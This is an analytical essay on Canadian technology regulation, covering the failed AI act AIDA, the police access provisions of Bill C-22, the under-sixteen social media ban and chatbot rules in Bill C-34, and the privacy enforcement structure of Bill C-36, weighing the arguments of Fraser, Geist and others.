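The firm's fourth lesson, which doesn't appear in Fraser's testimony, was that the commissioner should be an independent officer of Parliament. Under AIDA, the commissioner would have been a civil servant in the department of the minister responsible for the AI industry, with only the powers the minister chose to delegate.

Many others also wanted the commissioner to be independent of the minister, including the lawyers David Young and Alexander Jarvie, who both argue for this on openparliament.ca. The Canadian Bar Association wanted the commissioner to take over the minister's enforcement role and the new tribunal to decide cases and impose penalties. This would have separated investigators from judges, as Fraser wanted in privacy cases.

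McInnes Cooper weakened its case by wrongly listing the Competition Commissioner and the Human Rights Commissioner as officers of Parliament. Cabinet appoints both. The other two on its list, the Privacy Commissioner and the Auditor General, are officers of Parliament. The Competition Commissioner heads a bureau within the same industry department that would have housed the AI commissioner, so there was Canadian precedent for that arrangement. The important difference is that the Competition Act gives the Competition Commissioner powers directly, and the minister can't take them back.

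### Research before release

The fifth lesson is to exempt research and development, or at least to regulate it lightly. McInnes Cooper argued that AI reasonably presents a risk "only" when someone deploys and uses it, so the paperwork should come at that stage. Europe's AI Act similarly exempts systems made solely for scientific research and most development work before release. That's sensible for a graduate student testing a small model. The Bar Association also worried that heavy documentation would discourage researchers in a field where Canada had invested public money and was doing well.

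But it is doubtful as a general claim about AI. People can be harmed while a company is building a system, for example if the company trains it on stolen personal information, which AIDA would have made an offence. Shee wanted the act to cover more of this early work, including how companies collect and label data.

A company can also run a system internally without ever releasing it. The firm's wording arguably covers this case, because the company has already "used" the system. Fraser's version is harder to defend, because he said the risk starts when a product reaches the public.

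The Bar Association's test was better because it would have exempted pure research only if there was no public-facing deployment and no "real risk of harm". The Act would then not have applied to the graduate student, but would still have applied to a company whose internal system could hurt people.

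## The bills of 2025 and 2026 on police access, online safety and privacy

The government did not bring AIDA back after it died in January 2025. In June 2026 it published a national AI strategy and, within about two weeks, introduced an online safety bill and a privacy bill (Karadeglija, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*, Canadian Press, 2026). The online safety bill, C-34, includes rules for chatbots. The privacy bill, C-36, would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules and includes a provision on automated decisions. *Bill C-36 and Canadian Privacy Reform*, by Gittens, Promislow and colleagues at the law firm Bennett Jones (2026), described the bill as a further step in carrying out the AI strategy, "AI for All".

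Neither bill is a general AI law, and in late August Fraser still expected a separate one. Geist (2026), in *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 280*, listed AI regulation among the digital bills before Parliament in late October, but he may have meant the chatbot rules in Bill C-34.

Bill C-22, on police access to data, has advanced furthest. The Senate passed it with amendments on December 3, 2026, by 58 votes to 6, so it must return to the House of Commons. Members of Parliament began debating Bill C-34 on October 21. In mid-November, Geist (2026) said in *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 283* that he expected it to reach committee within weeks. In late August, Bill C-36 was waiting for its second-reading debate.

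### Police access

The lawful access dispute resumed in June 2025 with Bill C-2, the Strong Borders Act. On his podcast, Fraser (2025) called it a "Trojan horse", because a bill about the border contained a law that would let the government secretly order backdoors (hidden ways around security) in communications systems. Another part of the bill would have let police demand customer information from any service provider without going to court. The government dropped that power, consulted critics including Fraser, and then introduced Bill C-22.

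On May 7, 2026, Fraser testified about the new bill before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Safety and National Security. He appeared in a personal capacity, though his clients receive the kind of orders at issue. He praised the consultation but called Part 2 of the bill "very problematic".

Part 1 gives police and CSIS, Canada's intelligence service, new ways to get information. An officer who has only a phone number may now need several production orders to find out which company serves it. Toronto's police chief, Myron Demkiw, told the committee that his detectives had used 1,900 production orders in 20 months. Under the bill, police could require a telecom company to confirm whether it serves the number. Fraser did not object to this power in his opening statement.

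He objected to the next step, when police ask a judge to order the company to identify the customer. Police now need reasonable grounds to believe that the legal conditions are met, but the bill would require only reasonable grounds to suspect it. In Canadian law, the first standard roughly means a probability and the second a possibility. The order could go to anyone who serves the public, including hospitals and hotels, and would cover every type of subscriber information they hold. Fraser's examples were the serial number of a patient's CPAP breathing machine and the digital IDs of someone's AirTags. He wanted Parliament to narrow the orders or keep the higher standard, and predicted that the courts would otherwise find a Charter violation.

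Anthony Housefather, a Liberal member, defended the lower standard by saying that an officer must also suspect that the information will help an investigation, though the clause he read out governs the demand to confirm service, not the production order. He was open to limiting the order to details such as a name and address. Leah West, a national security law scholar, thought the suspicion standard was constitutionally defensible if judges could authorise only the categories of information that police needed. Her amendment would deal with both of Fraser's examples and still let police move faster.

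Under Part 2, cabinet could require "core providers" to install and maintain the means to give authorities access, and the public safety minister could impose similar duties on a single company by secret order. Part 2 probably covers cloud services, online games and messaging apps. Fraser wanted Parliament to remove the secret orders. He warned that the minister could have an Amazon Alexa turned into a listening device. Police can already ask a judge for an assistance order, which makes a company help carry out a warrant, and Fraser said nobody from law enforcement had shown that assistance orders were inadequate.

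West had told the committee an hour earlier that an order could require such a capability, but that police would still need a warrant to listen. The Intelligence Commissioner would also have to approve the order. Fraser said this check depended on the commissioner's "goodwill", which understates it, since the commissioner is a retired judge independent of the minister. But the secrecy of these orders is a real problem. West had no answer when the Conservative Dane Lloyd asked what a company should do if it advertised that nobody could turn on its microphones remotely and a secret order made that untrue.

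### Encryption, metadata and entry without a warrant

The day before the hearing, Public Safety Canada posted on X that it was "fiction" that Bill C-22 would require backdoors. Fraser replied that nothing in the bill would prevent the government from ordering them. The department relies on an exemption that lets a provider refuse a requirement that would create a "systemic vulnerability" (anoni.net, *Senate committee review of Canada's Bill C-22*, 2026).

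West thought the exemption already protected encryption and worried more about gaps for hardware and operating systems. Geist, testifying beside Fraser, pointed to other sections that seemed to make compliance unconditional. If West is right, Fraser went too far in saying there was "nothing" to stop a backdoor. But a company would still have to argue against the government in secret, relying on disputed wording. Fraser proposed an express ban on undermining encryption.

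On December 3, senators voted 49 to 13 against a similar amendment from Yuen Pau Woo, under which Part 2 could not have compelled a provider to decrypt information or weaken end-to-end encryption. According to Geist's *I Obviously Believe It Can* (2026), Senator Tony Dean argued that the amendment would erode a framework police had wanted for two decades, and that it was unnecessary because the bill did not touch end-to-end encryption. If the second claim is true, the government would have given up very little by accepting the amendment. Fraser made much the same point in May, when he said he could see no reason to leave out such guardrails.

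Metadata is information about a communication other than its content, such as who contacted whom, when and from where. The original bill let the government make core providers keep all their customers' metadata for up to a year. Fraser said this would turn every cellphone into a "retrospective tracking device" and would almost certainly violate the Charter. He also worried that foreign police might seek the records, for example to find out who had sought reproductive health care in Canada. West had already pointed to part of that risk. The bill does not require the conduct under investigation abroad to be a crime in Canada, so it would be up to the minister to refuse such a request.

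Before Fraser spoke, Sima Acan, a Liberal member, suggested to the police chiefs that a year was reasonable, since Britain keeps metadata for a year and Australia for two. Geist pointed out in his opening statement that the European Union's top court had struck down blanket retention. Robert Diab, a law professor, made the fullest Charter argument. He said that police have needed at least reasonable suspicion since 2014 to make a company preserve someone's data, so Parliament must have thought that preservation itself affects privacy. Diab's argument is persuasive, but Fraser's "almost certainly" is too strong, because Diab could not name a case in which a Canadian court had decided the point.

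The House cut the maximum to six months before it passed the bill on June 18. The government had shut down debate to get it through, and Liberals dismissed privacy fears (Global News, *Liberals dismiss ‘tinfoil hat’ privacy fears as lawful access bill passes*). In November a Senate committee voted down an amendment that would have limited retention to data companies already collect, one of the guardrails Fraser had requested. Geist (2026) reported in *Doubling Down on Metadata* that the committee then split 6–6 on whether to reopen the question.

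The chair cut off Fraser's opening statement before he reached his last objection, which was to section 20 of Part 2, but Fraser posted the full text. Section 20 would let people designated by the minister enter any premises without a warrant or notice, and examine, copy and remove information there. Fraser said this disproved the government's claim that Part 2 created no new authority to obtain data. Canadian courts allow inspectors to enter regulated businesses without a warrant to check that they are following the rules. But an inspector at a phone company could also see its customers' records, so it would make sense to limit what inspectors may copy and whom they may give it to.

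By August, Fraser considered Part 1 "largely fixed" and Part 2 improved but still "deeply problematic". The Senate has since added a rule requiring cabinet and the minister to be satisfied that each obligation they impose is necessary and proportionate. The rule would give companies clearer grounds for challenging the use of the powers Fraser objected to, but it would not ban any of those powers. The government opposed the change, and the House can still reject it.

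### Accounts for people under sixteen

Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would require designated social media services to bar anyone under sixteen from having an account. Platforms would also have to label realistic AI-generated images and audio, and remove child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, including deepfakes, within 24 hours. The new Digital Safety Commission could impose penalties of up to $20 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever is greater.

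Fraser set out his case against the age rule on September 14 in *Why Bill C-34’s Social Media Ban for Kids Is Unconstitutional* (2026). The Charter protects freedom of expression, which includes posting a video or commenting on politics, for teenagers as much as for adults. A government may limit that freedom if it can pass the Oakes test, from a 1986 Supreme Court case. The test requires that the government have an important objective, that the measure be rationally connected to that objective, that it interfere with the right no more than is reasonably necessary, and that its benefits justify the harm.

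Fraser conceded the first two steps, because children do face risks on social media and a service can't harm a child who is not using it. He thought the rule would fail the third, minimal impairment. The bill already provides for parental controls, blocking tools, age-appropriate design and measures against harmful content, and the government would have to justify going further and excluding everyone under sixteen. Fraser cited *RJR-MacDonald*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a broad ban on tobacco advertising and stressed that a complete ban on expression is harder to justify than a partial one.

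The government's best precedent is *Irwin Toy*, the 1989 decision that upheld Quebec's ban on advertising to children under thirteen. Fraser drew an important distinction between the two laws, which is that Quebec restricted what advertisers could say to children, while Bill C-34 restricts what young people can say themselves. But the court also said it would not make legislatures choose the least ambitious way to protect vulnerable groups when the social science was uncertain. A challenge to Bill C-34 could therefore depend on how well safer design works, and Fraser's post includes no evidence on that.

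Fraser had a recent example from France, where on August 14 the Constitutional Council struck down the core of a law restricting social media for children under fifteen. By his account, the Council accepted that children needed protection but objected that the law could cover services not shown to be dangerous. The law also treated all children under fifteen alike and, like Bill C-34, gave parents no way to allow access.

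Fraser acknowledged that the French and Canadian tests differ and that Bill C-34 is somewhat narrower. Cabinet would choose which services the rule covered, teenagers could still look at some public material without an account, and companies would have to destroy the information they used to check ages. A service could get an exemption by showing that it had adequate safeguards for children.

The exemption is the most important of these differences, because it would give companies a reason to make their services safer and would answer part of the French objection. Fraser expected the ban to take effect years before the Commission was ready to grant exemptions. If he is right, this is a serious flaw, but Parliament could fix it by delaying the ban.

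The government has said little about how exemptions would work. Geist (2026), in *Regulator First, Rules Later*, reported that when Culture Minister Marc Miller was asked what standard a platform would have to meet, he said the regulator would write the guidelines. In October, the government published a statement defending the bill under the Charter. Geist, who had already argued that the ban was unconstitutional, objected in *Making the Case Against Its Own Bill* (2026) that the statement cited no evidence or case law and itself named less restrictive alternatives to the ban. The Canadian Bar Association, in *The Safe Social Media Act falls short on kids’ online safety*, asked for amendments to protect children's distinct rights.

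Fraser thought the rule might violate adults' rights too, since a service can't find the under-sixteens without checking everyone's age.

He much preferred the Children's Privacy Code, which the Privacy Commissioner released on October 20. The code expects parents to consent to the use of data about children aged twelve and under, and expects children to receive explanations from age six. From thirteen, young people generally consent for themselves. Fraser considered this recognition of children's growing abilities the most important part of the code. He also credited the Commissioner for consulting a council of students aged fourteen to seventeen, who wanted more control over their data.

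Under the code, a fifteen-year-old could agree to a social media company's use of their data, but under Bill C-34 they could not open an account. This supports Fraser's argument that the ban is blunt, but the two measures deal with different risks. A teenager can understand what an app does with personal information and still be bullied on it or find it hard to stop using.

### Chatbots, training data and automated decisions

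Fraser has written less about the AI provisions in these bills than about the age rule. His June post *"Online Harms" is back* (2026), originally written for the Canadian Technology Law Association's newsletter, explains that chatbot operators would have to take measures to stop their systems from posing as humans or licensed professionals, or encouraging self-harm. In August he added that operators would have to guard against unhealthy emotional relationships between users and chatbots. He called the bill one of Canada's first significant attempts to regulate consumer-facing generative AI directly, but he didn't say in either post whether he supported the chatbot duties. His main complaint was that Parliament was leaving too much to later regulations, which was also a common criticism of AIDA.

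Bill C-36 would apply to AI through its rules on personal information. *Is the feds’ digital privacy bill enlightened or uncertain?*, in the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine, summarises two of its provisions. People would have a right to have a human decision-maker explain how an automated decision was made. The definition of personal information would also include inferences, so if a shop's software guessed from someone's purchases that she was pregnant, the guess would be covered. An explanation could help someone challenge a refused loan, but it would come after the decision, whereas AIDA would have made companies look for biased output in high-impact systems and reduce the risk.

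In *Canada's proposed new privacy law* (2026), Fraser wrote that AIDA "didn't belong in Bill C-27 in the first place", as he had told members of Parliament in 2023. Given how strongly the government favoured AI adoption, he was surprised that Bill C-36 did not expressly let companies collect publicly available personal information from the internet to train AI models. He did not say what limits such a permission should have.

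Without it, a developer that did not want to ask for consent would probably rely on the bill's exception for "legitimate interests". The developer would have to assess the possible harm to the people concerned, reduce it, and conclude that its own interest outweighed any remaining harm. Teresa Scassa, who holds a research chair in information law at the University of Ottawa, told National Magazine that this exception favours business. It would let a company disclose personal information as well as use it, so a company that people had never dealt with could obtain their data without their knowledge.

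Fraser's complaints about consent were more practical, and one of them seems mistaken. The bill bars companies from relying on implied consent when they collect or use information to provide a product that someone has requested. Fraser called this "just dumb", because a cashier might have to recite how the data would be processed before a customer could tap a card for a burger. But the clauses he quotes also let a company collect and use information without consent when a sale requires it and a reasonable person would expect it, so the cashier would not need to recite anything.

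Bill C-36 also covers sending personal information abroad, an issue over which Fraser fought the Privacy Commissioner in 2019. Companies would have to assess the privacy risks before sending the information out of Canada, but the bill sets no separate consent rule for foreign transfers. Fraser said in 2019 that a change of this kind was for Parliament to make. Chantal Bernier, a former interim privacy commissioner now at the law firm Dentons, welcomed the assessment requirement because foreign governments can reach data stored in their countries. Scassa worried that small organisations would lack the resources to comply.

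### The new privacy regulator

The largest dispute over Bill C-36 is about who would enforce it. The Privacy Commissioner would keep oversight of only the federal public sector. A new Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner within the Digital Safety Commission would oversee businesses, and that commission would be renamed the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission.

The new commissioner would investigate a company and could propose orders and penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater. The proposed orders and penalties would take effect if the company did nothing. If it objected, the Commission would hear the case, and the company could then appeal to the Federal Court.

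Fraser objected that the new commissioner would be less independent of the government than the Privacy Commissioner, who is an officer of Parliament. His firm had raised a similar concern about AIDA's proposed commissioner. He also objected that one institution would both investigate and judge cases, using the same staff, with no clear separation between the two roles in the bill's text. He wanted the existing Privacy Commissioner to investigate and recommend penalties, and the new Commission to hear appeals. In 2023 he had preferred the Federal Court to a new tribunal, but he has consistently wanted different bodies to investigate and decide.

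Bernier was taken aback by the plan at first but came to see it as "enlightened". A deepfake made from someone's photographs is both a privacy problem and an online safety problem, so she thought it made sense to have one regulator for both. She was not worried about independence, because the Competition Bureau and the CRTC, Canada's broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, work well without being agents of Parliament.

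Her examples differ in whether they meet Fraser's second objection. The Competition Bureau investigates companies but must take contested cases to a separate tribunal or a court, which is the separation Fraser wants. The CRTC is closer to the model in Bill C-36, because its staff issue penalties under Canada's anti-spam law and its commissioners hear challenges to them. A combined regulator can therefore work, but Parliament would need to write the internal separation into the bill.

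Scassa shared Fraser's concern about independence and added that the move would lose the Privacy Commissioner's experience, credibility and networks. The five members of the new Commission would not need a background in privacy. She also criticised their renewable five-year terms, which could make members wary of displeasing the government that reappoints them. The Privacy Commissioner's term is also renewable, but it lasts seven years, and the government needs Parliament's support to remove the Commissioner early. Fraser and Scassa have the better argument on independence, because Bernier shows that a less independent regulator can do good work but doesn't show how reducing independence would improve privacy enforcement.

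Fraser's other main objection was to the new right to sue. Under PIPEDA, someone who has complained to the Commissioner can seek damages in the Federal Court after the investigation. Bill C-36 would let anyone affected by a violation sue for loss or injury in either the Federal Court or a provincial superior court. Fraser gave the example of the Tim Hortons app, which regulators found had collected location data unlawfully. The app had about 1.6 million active users in July 2020, and he thought lawsuits from even a small share of them could overwhelm courts that already stay serious criminal charges because of delay.

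The Tim Hortons example is less alarming than Fraser suggests. He noted himself that the claims went ahead as a few class actions and ended in a settlement worth about $16 million in gift cards. The bill also requires claimants to show loss or injury, so it should not reward the "no harm, no foul" cases he described. His proposal to send all the claims to the Federal Court is more convincing, because Ottawa would pay for the lawsuits its own law created. It would also let one court manage similar claims together without taking away anyone's right to sue.
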